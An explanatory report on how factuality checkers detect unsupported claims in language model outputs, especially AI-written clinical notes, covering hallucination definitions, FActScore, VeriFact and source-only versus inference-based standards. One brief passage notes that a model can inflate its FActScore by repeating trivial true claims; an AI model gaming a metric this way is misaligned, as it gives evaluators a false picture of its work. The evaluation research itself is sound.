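# Detecting unsupported claims in language model outputs by field and by task

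## How a checker decides that a claim is unsupported

A factuality checker is a program that reads the output of a large language model and flags statements that the evidence it has been given does not support. Language models write fluently and confidently even when a statement is unsupported, so the wording alone rarely reveals that a statement is false. The checker has to compare the text with something else, such as a document, a recording or the medical literature. What it flags depends on which of these it receives and how much reasoning it may use to connect the evidence to the statement.

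A clinical note that a language model wrote from the transcript of a consultation shows the difficulty. The note gives the diagnosis as "Peptic ulcer disease". *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) prints both the transcript and the note. The patient described three weeks of burning pain in the upper stomach, worse after meals and at night, and almost daily ibuprofen for six months. The doctor stopped the ibuprofen, started a drug to protect the stomach lining and ordered a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The doctor never said that the patient had an ulcer. A checker that searches the transcript for the diagnosis won't find it, but a physician who read the same transcript might well write the same diagnosis, perhaps adding "probable" because the test results were still to come.

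### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

Faithfulness is consistency with a given source, whether or not the source is right. Factuality is agreement with the real world, whatever the source contains. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines the two independently, and an output can have one without the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text supplied to a model gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The answer is true but unfaithful, since a faithful answer would have repeated the text's wrong date.

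Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for both of these ideas. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) said that a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it is not supported by the input document. They called a hallucination intrinsic when the model misuses material from the document, and extrinsic when it adds material that is not in the document. One of their news articles named Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London, and one system called him a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another system dated the election to 2016, which is extrinsic because the article gave no year, although the date was correct. Maynez and colleagues called such true additions factual hallucinations and favoured tolerating them where they improve a summary, but acknowledged that the field had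 reached no consensus.

Maynez and colleagues' annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of one-sentence summaries, and more than 90% of the extrinsic ones were erroneous. The summaries came from systems built in 2020 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. The definitions have held up better. They do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations, so whether the ulcer diagnosis is exempt depends on who is making the inference.

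Later papers kept the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them differently. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, uses "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for output that nobody can verify against it. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) redefine extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data and treat factuality as a separate problem. By their definition, a model whose training data ends in 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo rather than Paris as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. They also classify text as intrinsic hallucination when the input does not support it, so an invented detail in a summary can be extrinsic in the survey and intrinsic in *HalluLens*.

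A claim is a single statement from the output that can be judged on its own. It is supported if the evidence backs it, contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it, and unaddressed if the evidence does neither. The ulcer patient denied vomiting, so a note that recorded vomiting would contradict the transcript. Nobody in the consultation mentioned colorectal cancer, so a claim that the patient had a family history of it would be unaddressed. Contradicted and unaddressed claims both count as unsupported, though an unsupported claim may still be true.

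### From text to score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the field the procedure that many checkers of long text still follow. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and checked the results against Wikipedia. The procedure runs in four steps:

1. Split the text into claims, a step known as decomposition.
2. Find the evidence that bears on each claim.
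3. Judge each claim against that evidence.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

FActScore splits sentences because they are too coarse a unit to judge. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, and a single verdict on such a sentence must be partly wrong. A model's FActScore is the average of the step-four fraction over the prompts it does not refuse. By human annotation, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and the search-assisted PerplexityAI scored 71.5%, though these figures are now only of historical interest.

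Five claims from the ulcer patient's note show the arithmetic, with the transcript as the only evidence and no clinical inference allowed.

| Claim in the note | What the transcript contains | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Burning upper-stomach pain for three weeks | The patient's own description | Supported |
| Allergy to penicillin | The patient's report of a rash | Supported |
| Tenderness when the doctor presses on the upper stomach | The doctor's finding on examination | Supported |
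| Peptic ulcer disease | No such diagnosis | Unaddressed |
| Smoking history of 15 pack-years | About fifteen years of smoking, no daily amount | Unaddressed |

Three of the five claims have support, so the score is 60%. The pack-year claim is unsupported because a pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year, and the patient never gave a daily amount. If the checker splits the first claim into three (the pain burns, it is in the upper stomach, and it has lasted three weeks), the score rises to five out of seven, or 71%, even though the note is unchanged.

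The choice of splitting method also changes average scores across many texts. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran seven splitting methods on the same set of biographies and obtained average FActScores from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of that range comes from one method, which used a grammatical parser and often produced claims that the original sentence did not make. Among the methods that prompted a language model to do the splitting, scores stayed between 33.0% and 35.3%, even though one produced twice as many claims as another. Scores varied more for medical answers. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) obtained scores from 45.3% to 65.2% for the same answers and evidence, depending on the splitting method.

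A model can also exploit the formula, because it gives every claim equal weight and does not reward informative claims. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times can earn a perfect score.

Splitting is useful when a long sentence contains one bad part. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives a biomedical example, a sentence that combined three assertions about a gene variant. The automatic judge accepted the whole sentence, and rejected the one faulty assertion only when it was checked alone. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) finds that splitting helps when each part comes with evidence matched to it, but can make no difference or do harm when the evidence is coarse or the verdicts on the parts are noisy.

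Finding evidence may be the most fragile step. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored biographies with VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that checks each claim against ten web search results. When they checked the claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead, the supported share of long responses fell by about twenty percentage points. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. A true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no evidence for it. Splitting responses into claims was also unstable, as two runs over the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

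FActScore's labels have a related weakness, because "Not-supported" merges contradicted and unaddressed claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 such claims from PerplexityAI. In 43% of them, a sentence in Wikipedia directly conflicted with the claim. They classed another 23% as page-level contradictions, usually because Wikipedia didn't mention a fact they thought it would have included if true. For example, the biography put the actress Julia Faye in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither Wikipedia page mentioned the other. Treating an omission as evidence that a claim is false is reasonable for a film credit, but unreliable for a fifteen-minute consultation, where most true things about the patient go unsaid.

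Newer systems mostly keep the same steps but organize them differently. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriFastScore, which trains one model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly a single pass. *EAVer* (2026) argues that fixed pipelines repeat searches across related claims and cannot be trained end to end, so it uses one trained agent for the whole task.

### Two kinds of judge

Checkers usually use an entailment classifier or an LLM judge to decide whether a claim is supported. An entailment classifier is a comparatively small model trained on labelled pairs of texts to predict whether the first makes the second true. It outputs probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral, which match the three relations above. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores correlated better with human judgements of faithfulness than word-overlap measures did.

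The checker still has to turn three probabilities into one decision. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. The paper compares each claim with other answers that the model gives to the same prompt, rather than with a source, but the same formulas work with a source. The choice of formula determines whether a claim is penalized when the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Suppose the classifier gives the ulcer diagnosis 0.10 for entailment, 0.05 for contradiction and 0.85 for neutral, and the checker passes any claim that scores at least 0.5. If the score is the entailment probability, the claim gets 0.10 and fails. If the score is one minus the contradiction probability, it gets 0.95 and passes. A third formula ignores the neutral probability and divides entailment by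 the sum of entailment and contradiction, which gives 0.67, so the claim also passes.

An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to judge whether a claim is supported, and its instructions explicitly set the standard for support. Vachhani and colleagues instructed one judge to mark as hallucinated anything that the speakers had not directly stated. They gave another judge medical reference material and instructed it to accept whatever a trained clinician would reasonably infer. The first judge flagged the ulcer diagnosis and the second accepted it, but both rejected an invented family history of colorectal cancer. This flexibility also makes the verdicts depend on the choice of model. When Amatya and colleagues used a different judge to regrade short answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, up to a third of the labels changed.

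### Measuring the checker

A checker can report a nearly correct average while misjudging individual claims, because the supported claims it wrongly flags offset the unsupported ones it misses. Min and colleagues included a coin-flipping baseline that scored every system at 50%, only 7.5 points from the 42.5% that human annotators gave InstructGPT. Anyone who acts on individual flags therefore needs a measure of the checker's accuracy on individual claims.

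Suppose 20 of 100 claims are unsupported, and a checker flags 25 claims, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of unsupported claims that it catches, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 67%, and it drops sharply if either is low. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all claims that are unsupported.

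Many papers also use "precision" for the FActScore fraction, the share of a model's claims that have support. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures the matching "factual recall", the share of relevant facts that the output covers. Unlike factual recall, FActScore doesn't account for omissions, so a model that writes only three safe sentences may score very well on it.

Most checkers give each claim a score and flag claims above a threshold. If the score measures confidence that the claim is correct, as in Bouchard and colleagues' work, the checker flags claims below the threshold instead. Suppose a checker of the first kind gives two unsupported claims scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two supported claims scores of 0.6 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches one unsupported claim and raises one false alarm. Lowering it to 0.3 catches both unsupported claims, with the same false alarm. AUROC, the area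 under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. In this example, the unsupported claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A checker is well calibrated if its scores match how often claims are unsupported, so that about 80 of every 100 claims it scores at 0.8 are unsupported. Halving every score would make a well-calibrated checker poorly calibrated, but it would not change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

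All of these numbers depend on how reliable the human labels are. Two of the researchers on Amatya and colleagues' study independently labelled 300 claims and agreed on 78%. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, even though the researchers counted claims as unsupported when the evidence was inconclusive.

### Three standards of support

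Whether a checker labels a claim unsupported depends on what the checker counts as support. Under a source-only standard, the source must state the claim or a paraphrase of it. Under an inference standard, a claim is also supported if a trained practitioner would reasonably infer it from the source. Under an outside-evidence standard, a claim is supported if reliable evidence beyond the source, such as medical literature, backs it.

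When a checker switches from the source-only standard to the inference standard, the ulcer diagnosis counts as supported, and the score for the five claims in the table rises from 60% to 80%. The pack-years claim remains unsupported because even a trained clinician couldn't infer how many cigarettes the patient smoked a day. Field and task both influence which standard a checker applies. A hospital auditing its notes may have a transcript of each consultation to check them against, but a chatbot answering a stranger's health question often has no source document.

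## The view that only the source counts as support

The case for the source-only standard in medicine rests on how people use clinical notes. A specialist who opens the ulcer patient's note a month later wasn't at the consultation, and will read each line as a report of something the patient said or the doctor found, concluded or did. The specialist will take "Peptic ulcer disease" to mean that the doctor made the diagnosis, when the doctor was still waiting for a test result. The patient may well have an ulcer, but the note would still misreport the consultation.

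An inference is also easier to add later than to remove. The specialist can suspect an ulcer from reading about the burning pain and the six months of ibuprofen. Once the note contains the diagnosis, nobody can tell from the note alone whether the doctor or the software made it. The 15 pack-years likewise look like a figure the patient gave.

A false entry can be harder to notice when it is medically plausible. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. According to a language model's summary of his hospital stay, doctors intubated him because his septic shock was getting worse. Worsening shock is a believable reason to put someone on a ventilator, but the nursing notes show that doctors intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube shortly after he returned to intensive care.

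False entries can also spread, because clinicians copy text between notes and write new summaries from old ones. If the record gave the wrong reason for the intubation and the next summary repeated it, a checker that compared the two would find support for the error.

### How often notes go beyond the transcript

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, applied a source-only rule to notes that GPT-4 wrote from consultation transcripts, most of them from mock primary care appointments. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, which produced 450 notes. For each note, two doctors from a group of 50 read every sentence and labelled it a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it. They also checked the transcripts for clinically relevant sentences that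 the notes had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

The rule counts speculation about the cause of a condition as a hallucination, of a type called "causality", unless the transcript explicitly supports it. The other three types are fabrications, negations that reverse a clinical fact, and statements that mix unrelated topics. Negations made up 30% of the hallucinations and appeared mostly in the plan for the patient's care. Asgari and colleagues considered them the most concerning type, because someone who has only the note may be unable to tell which version is true.

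| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two headline percentages have different denominators, so comparing them understates how much more common omissions were. The notes had about nine omissions for every hallucination. Hallucinations were more likely to be major, but there were still more than three major omissions for every major hallucination. Checking whether the source supports each claim in a note would find none of these omissions.

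An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. For major errors, the researchers used a method from medical device certification. They rated the possible harm on five levels, from minor injury or inconvenience to the death or permanent incapacity of several patients, and combined that rating with the likelihood of the error. Doctors did the labelling on the company's own platform, CREOLA (Clinical Review of LLMs and AI).

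The company is Tortus AI, which develops software for writing clinical notes. All of the paper's authors worked there, so the two who reviewed all the doctors' labels and scored the severity of the errors had an interest in the result. The 1.47% rate also combines results from very different setups. One structured prompt produced nine hallucinations in 25 notes, while a workflow that first extracted a list of facts from the transcript produced 54, more than a quarter of the total. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for reported hallucination rates, with this study at the bottom. Because GPT-4 is also an old model, the study's method is more useful than its rate.

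### Checking a summary against the patient's record

Human review of this kind is slow. In a study by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, as Clinical Trials Arena reports, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. Chung and colleagues built VeriFact to automate the work for text about hospital patients. Their test documents were "brief hospital course" narratives, the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. The source is the patient's own electronic health record, and the system works through it in four steps:

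1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrites the narrative as short statements that each assert one thing. It does the same to every note in the patient's record, and the system stores the results as facts in a searchable database.
2. For each claim in the narrative, the system retrieves up to 50 facts from the database. The best versions search by both meaning and shared words, then use a second model to rank the results by relevance.
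3. The same Llama model, now acting as an LLM judge, reads the claim beside the retrieved facts, along with details such as the type of note each fact came from. It returns a verdict of Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, and a reason.
4. The system reports the share of claims with each verdict and summarises the reasons.

Not Addressed means that the record does not mention the matter. Not Supported covers claims that the record contradicts and claims that it supports only in part. In the summary of the man with the infected bile duct, VeriFact labeled 27 claims Supported, two Not Supported, and one Not Addressed. One of the Not Supported claims gave the reason for the intubation, and the Not Addressed claim was that he arrived with vomiting.

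To test the system, the researchers took 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised hospital records. For each patient they used a clinician's original narrative and a new one that Llama wrote from the notes. They split every narrative both into sentences and into single claims, which gave 13,290 items. Three clinicians labelled each item, and the majority verdict became the reference label. Where all three disagreed, other clinicians adjudicated. The first round of labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per verdict. The 25 clinicians who did it were all co-authors, but they did not know whether a person or a model had written the text. A later release of the dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 items and matches the published version of the study.

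### What the agreement figures leave out

The abstract of the January 2025 preprint compares VeriFact's best agreement with the reference labels, 92.7% for sentences, with the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5% for single claims, and suggests that the system exceeds the average clinician. These figures use different units, but the preprint's results allow a comparison on the same ones.

| Text | Two clinicians | VeriFact and the reference labels |
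|---|---|---|
| Model-written, single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Model-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Clinician-written, single claims | 73.3% | 64.9% |
| Clinician-written, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |

On single claims from model-written summaries, VeriFact's lead almost disappears, and on single claims from clinician-written ones it does worse. (The preprint's appendix prints the last two VeriFact figures as 94.9% and 96.8%, but their confidence intervals show that these are misprints.)

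Even on the same units, the clinicians' column measures agreement between two individuals, while VeriFact's measures agreement between one system and a majority. Suppose three clinicians label 100 claims, agree on 83 and split two to one on the other 17. Any two of them agree on about 89% of the claims on average, but each sides with the majority on about 94%, partly because each clinician's own vote counts toward the majority. Still, a system that agrees with the majority 89% of the time does not necessarily match an individual clinician, even though two clinicians agree with each other at the same rate.

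The study's published version, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025, tested several newer judges, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives the study's best agreement as 93.2%, again beside 88.5% for clinicians. If 93.2% is also a figure for sentences, the comparison has the same flaw as the preprint's.

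A program can also score well overall but do poorly on the claims that matter most. If VeriFact's verdicts on the 30 claims about the man with the infected bile duct are right, a program that labelled every claim Supported would score 90% on that summary and catch no errors. The 92.7% and 93.2% figures don't measure what share of the unsupported claims VeriFact caught.

The preprint reports that the system recognises supported claims well but often labels claims Not Supported where clinicians chose Not Addressed. The version that the researchers examined most closely never gave the Not Addressed label to a sentence from a model-written summary. For claims from clinician-written summaries, merging the two negative verdicts raises agreement from 64.9% to 79.2%, so much of the error there came from confusing the two. The same change adds only half a percentage point for claims from model-written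 summaries.

The clinicians had trouble with these claims too. When at least one of them chose Not Supported for a claim from a model-written summary, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34.0% of the time, compared with 88.7% when at least one chose Supported. Requiring a Not Supported label lowers agreement automatically, because it excludes every claim that all three accepted. But when three people split two to one, one pair out of three agrees, so 34.0% means that the clinicians were rarely unanimous that a claim was Not Supported.

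These disagreements weaken one attraction of the source-only standard, that it seems to replace medical judgement with a simple check of the record. Clinicians given the same notes and the same three definitions still often disagreed about whether the notes failed to support a claim. Their majority verdict is a reasonable reference, but it is least reliable for unsupported claims, which are the ones a checker is meant to find.

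### Splitting and searching dense notes

Clinical notes are hard to split into claims because clinicians write them in fragments. One record in the VeriFact data lists the seizure drug phenytoin among a patient's medicines and adds in brackets that he had not taken it for at least three weeks. A program that separated the drug's name from the bracketed comment would produce the false claim that he was taking it. Notes also contain instructions and questions, which are neither true nor false, and incomplete phrases such as "Found to be supratherapeutic", which omits what was above the intended level.

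When Chung and colleagues divided clinician-written narratives into sentences, 19.8% of the sentences were not valid claims, usually because they were incomplete or vague. Asking a language model to rewrite the text as single claims cut that share to 0.4%, but rewriting can introduce new errors. One summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound, followed by several conditions that the tests had not found. The model extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot examine. The claim is grammatical and has a clear subject, so it would pass a check of its form.

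Researchers built FactEHR, a dataset of 2,168 clinical notes and the claims that language models extracted from them, to study this splitting step on its own. In a system like VeriFact, which splits both the summary and the record, a splitting error can produce a claim that isn't in the summary or false evidence from the record.

The search for evidence also has a large effect. With five retrieved facts for each claim, one of the best versions of VeriFact agreed with the reference labels on 70.9% of claims from model-written summaries. With 50 facts, agreement rose to 88.8%, and the researchers saw no sign that it had levelled off. Restricting the search to the current hospital admission lowered agreement to 83.6%. A source-only verdict therefore depends on which documents count as the source and how many passages from them the judge receives.

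### When the record is wrong or incomplete

One objection to the standard is that health records contain mistakes. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, although misdiagnoses and outdated text that clinicians copy from note to note can remain there for years. A clinician may correct an error in a new note, but the old note stays in the database, and the system may retrieve it as evidence. VeriFact would pass a summary that repeats the mistake and might fail one that silently corrects it.

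A supporter of the standard can accept this and still object to the silent correction. If a model finds a likely error in the record, a clinician needs to know, and a summary that replaces the wrong entry hides the conflict. On this view, a source-only check establishes that the summary is faithful to the record, and someone else must check the record itself. This division of work is sensible in a hospital that reviews its records, but where nobody reviews them, mistakes copied from the record pass the check and wrongly appear verified.

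A different problem is that gaps in the record can make well-founded claims look unsupported. MIMIC-III contains notes from intensive care and reports from radiology and cardiology, but not notes from ordinary wards or outpatient clinics. The clinicians who wrote the original narratives had seen those missing notes and had talked to the patients and their colleagues, so many of their claims had no support in the available record, though the clinicians may have had good grounds for them. The same would happen with a new patient whose earlier records are in another hospital. It could also happen when a doctor corrects a model's draft from memory, and Chung and colleagues expect VeriFact's agreement to fall as clinicians edit drafts this way.

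Distinguishing contradicted claims from unaddressed ones is useful here. If the record contradicts a claim, someone should correct either the claim or the record. If the record doesn't address the claim, the clinician who was present may be able to confirm it and add it as new information. VeriFact has separate verdicts for this reason, but it is weak at choosing between them, so a hospital could not yet rely on the verdict alone to decide how to handle a flagged claim.

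VeriFact does not look for omissions either, and hospital experience suggests this matters in practice. Stanford researchers gave physicians daily AI-written discharge summaries that they could edit or ignore. The physicians reported some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. Training a model only to avoid unsupported claims may make omissions worse. To guard against this, *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) reports the number of supported claims and the output length, as well as the share of claims labelled Not Supported, in its tests on 20 of the VeriFact patients.

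### Paraphrase and the limits of a strict reading

The source-only standard accepts paraphrases. Clinicians rarely repeat a source word for word, so a checker that required exact wording would flag much ordinary medical writing. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, has a labelling rule for hospital-course narratives that lets a summary paraphrase and compress the record as long as it introduces or distorts no clinical facts. Under such a rule, a summary can say "high blood pressure" for "hypertension", but it cannot name the wrong side of the body or report that a value rose when it fell.

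*CARE* also has a middle label for claims that are grounded in the record but get a relevant detail slightly wrong without changing the clinical meaning. It treats one type of omission as a factual error. If a summary leaves out a turning point in the patient's illness and this changes the clinical meaning, the sentence counts as unsupported even if each remaining word has a basis in the record.

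This answers the objection about wording, but it leaves cases in which a rephrasing adds a medical conclusion. For example, the instructions for VeriFact's judge treat "severe cardiac disease" as Supported when a patient's heart scan shows that the left ventricle pumps out 23% of its blood with each beat, which is very low. Almost any doctor would agree, but the scan result is a measurement and "severe cardiac disease" is an interpretation of it. VeriFact therefore takes its evidence only from the patient's record but can count a claim as supported even if the record doesn't state it.

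Judges can be unstable when they have this freedom. One claim in the VeriFact data was that a patient's confusion came from taking the sleeping pill Ambien instead of methadone. A nurse had recorded the mix-up without connecting it to the confusion, and physicians had recorded infection as the likely cause. When the system listed the retrieved facts by relevance, the judge labeled the claim Not Supported and cited the infection. When it listed the same facts by date, the judge labeled the claim Supported and cited the nurse's note. This may be an unusual case, because the order of the facts made little difference to agreement across the whole dataset. But the error is of the kind that Asgari and colleagues classify as "causality", and a judge that required an explicit statement of the cause would have rejected the claim in either order.

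Such a judge would also reject some of what clinicians write themselves. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues applied their rule to notes that members of their clinical team had written from the transcripts, and found slightly more hallucinations than in the model's notes. Some of these may have been mistakes, and others may have been conclusions that a clinician drew from the conversation and wrote down as a normal part of the job, but a source-only rule counts both as hallucinations.

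## The view that a clinician's reasonable inference counts as support

Doctors' notes usually contain more than what people said aloud. Doctors translate the patient's words into clinical terms, condense an examination into a few stock phrases and name the likely problem. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (April 2026), Vachhani and colleagues argue that a checker that counts only explicit statements as support will flag much of this as hallucination. They work at Augnito Research, the research team of a company that sells clinical documentation software.

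Vachhani and colleagues studied notes in the SOAP format: Subjective (the patient's account), Objective (the examination findings), Assessment (the doctor's view of what is wrong) and Plan (what should happen next). The Assessment is an interpretation by design. Other clinicians will expect a working diagnosis in the note, such as "peptic ulcer", even if the doctor never said those words to the patient. Vachhani and colleagues use the term "over-literal evaluation bias" for treating a statement as unsupported because its wording is missing from the source.

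Proponents of this view warn that a literal checker inflates error rates, so a hospital might reject a model that reasons well. They also warn that developers who train a model to score well on such a checker may teach it to stop making inferences, which would produce notes that match the transcript but leave out the clinical reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that a missing assessment matters. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared the notes that three commercial AI scribes drafted from the same 142 consultations. One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis. In one case, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the advice, so the plan had no stated reason. The AI models that reviewed the errors rated 52 of the 53 findings of this kind as highly important. But those clinicians had stated their diagnoses,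 so this doesn't show that software should supply a diagnosis when the clinician gave none.

### Five tiers and two judges

Vachhani and colleagues sort the claims in a note into five tiers and divide the second tier into two parts. They count claims in the first three tiers as supported and those in the last two as hallucinated.

| Tier | What the note does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeats a statement | "I have a headache" becomes "headache" |
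| 2a | Paraphrases | "Pain after every meal" becomes "postprandial pain" |
| 2b | Swaps a brand name and a generic name | Glucophage becomes metformin |
| 3 | Makes a clinical inference | Burning upper-stomach pain and antacid use become "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) |
| 4 | Adds something with no basis | "No family history" becomes a family history of diabetes |
| 5 | Contradicts the patient | A patient who denies drinking gets an alcohol-related entry |

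The example for tier 4 belongs in tier 5, because a family history of diabetes contradicts what the patient said. A better example for tier 4 is one the paper uses elsewhere, a family history of colorectal cancer that nobody mentioned. The difficult boundary to draw is between tiers 3 and 4, where someone has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to support the inference.

Of the paper's two LLM judges, the literal one accepted only direct statements. The inference-aware one also accepted a trained clinician's reasonable inferences, and worked through each claim in five steps:

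1. State the claim.
2. Search the facts from the transcript for a direct mention, a synonym or a paraphrase.
3. Accept the claim if the search finds one.
4. If it doesn't, accept the claim anyway if it is a reasonable inference, a standard summary phrase or a clinical term for the patient's own words.
5. Otherwise, mark it as hallucinated and give the reason.

For each claim, the system also looked up related entries in SNOMED CT (a standard vocabulary of clinical terms), ICD-10 (the international classification of diseases) and lists of drug names. It gave these entries to the inference-aware judge along with the claim and the facts. The judge could use them to confirm, for instance, that two drug names refer to the same compound or that a group of symptoms fits a recognised diagnosis.

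The judge must always flag as unsupported a specific medication, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the transcript, and a procedure or test that nobody mentioned. It must also flag a diagnosis that nobody stated and the symptoms don't suggest, and any detail that contradicts a stated fact.

The test used 100 anonymised transcripts from specialties such as cardiology, dermatology and family medicine, with notes written by an unnamed language model. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% with the literal judge, 9.1% with the inference-aware judge and 10.4% with human annotators. The paper doesn't define this rate, but it is presumably the share of a note's claims marked as hallucinated, since both judges label claims.

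Allowing inference accounts for only part of the drop from 35.2% to 9.1%. The inference-aware judge also had the reference collection, the five steps and an instruction to search all four parts of the note's subject matter, so that an allergy recorded under Subjective could support a drug choice under Plan. The literal judge was also stricter than the source-only standard, which accepts paraphrases. For example, it flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", which means the same as "emesis". The paper lists ten claims from its sample consultation on which the two judges disagreed, five of which were paraphrases or drug names. A sensible source-only checker would have accepted those five, so its overall rate would probably have been well below 35.2%.

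### The stomach-pain note under both judges

In the sample consultation, the ulcer patient said that he took Zestril for his blood pressure, and the note lists lisinopril. The literal judge flagged the drug because its name doesn't appear in the transcript. The inference-aware judge accepted it because Zestril is a brand name for lisinopril. The literal judge was wrong, and it takes no medical judgement to see that.

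The ulcer diagnosis is harder. The inference-aware judge accepted it on the basis of the ibuprofen, the symptoms, the father's history and the order for an *H. pylori* test. Together these are good reasons to suspect an ulcer, but the note records one as fact. The paper's example of a legitimate inference is "Likely PUD", whereas the note has "Peptic ulcer disease" without the "likely". The note also includes a diagnosis of gastroesophageal reflux disease, in which stomach acid rises into the gullet, and reflux alone could explain much of the burning.

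The doctor ended the consultation by asking the patient to return in four weeks, or sooner if things got worse. The note adds, "Consider gastroenterology referral and upper endoscopy if symptoms persist". The literal judge flagged the referral because nobody had mentioned a specialist. The inference-aware judge accepted it because American and British guidelines recommend it when acid-reducing treatment fails. The endoscopy, a camera examination of the stomach, should fail under that judge's own rules because it is a procedure that nobody mentioned. The paper's table of verdicts lists only the referral.

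Another verdict seems to break the judge's instructions. The inference-aware judge accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs. Its instructions allow the phrase only if the vital signs are normal, but the doctor in the transcript reported no pulse, temperature or blood pressure. He only pressed on the patient's abdomen and listened to his bowel.

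### Details that the transcript does not support

The paper's table of verdicts omits several other details of the sample note. The comparison below is this report's own reading of the transcript and the note, not a finding by Vachhani and colleagues.

| Detail in the note | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|
| "15 pack-year history" | About fifteen years of smoking, no daily amount |
| "54-year-old" | No age |
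| Family history of peptic ulcer disease | The father's "stomach problems, ulcers I", where the line breaks off |
| Pain "frequently" wakes him | Pain "sometimes" wakes him |
| "Reassess in 4-8 weeks" | Follow-up in four weeks, or sooner |

None of the five is a clinical inference in the sense of tier 3. The first looks like one because the note turns an everyday description into a clinical measure, but the conversion depends on how many packs he smoked a day. The note's figure is right only if he averaged one pack a day. Fifteen years at half a pack a day is 7.5 pack-years, and at a pack and a half it is 22.5.

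The number could affect his care. In *Screening for Lung Cancer* (2021), the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended yearly scans for people aged 50 to 80 who have a 20 pack-year history and still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. This patient quit ten years ago. If he is 54, he doesn't qualify if the note is right about his smoking, but he does if he smoked a pack and a half a day. The transcript includes neither his age nor his pack-years.

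The age may still be correct. The doctor mentions the patient's chart during the consultation, and a chart would include a date of birth. A checker that sees only the transcript should label the age unaddressed, and someone with the chart could quickly confirm it. But scribes sometimes invent such details. In Fox and colleagues' comparison of three commercial products, invented names and sexes made up 93 of the 618 verified findings, and none of the products had access to a patient record.

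The patient's line about his father probably ended with "think", as in "ulcers, I think". Even without that word, he first mentioned vague "stomach problems" and then offered ulcers as an explanation, while the note calls the family history "significant for peptic ulcer disease". The lost doubt matters because Vachhani and colleagues list the family history among the reasons for accepting the ulcer diagnosis, so an uncertain memory of the father's illness, recorded as fact, helps support a firm diagnosis of the son.

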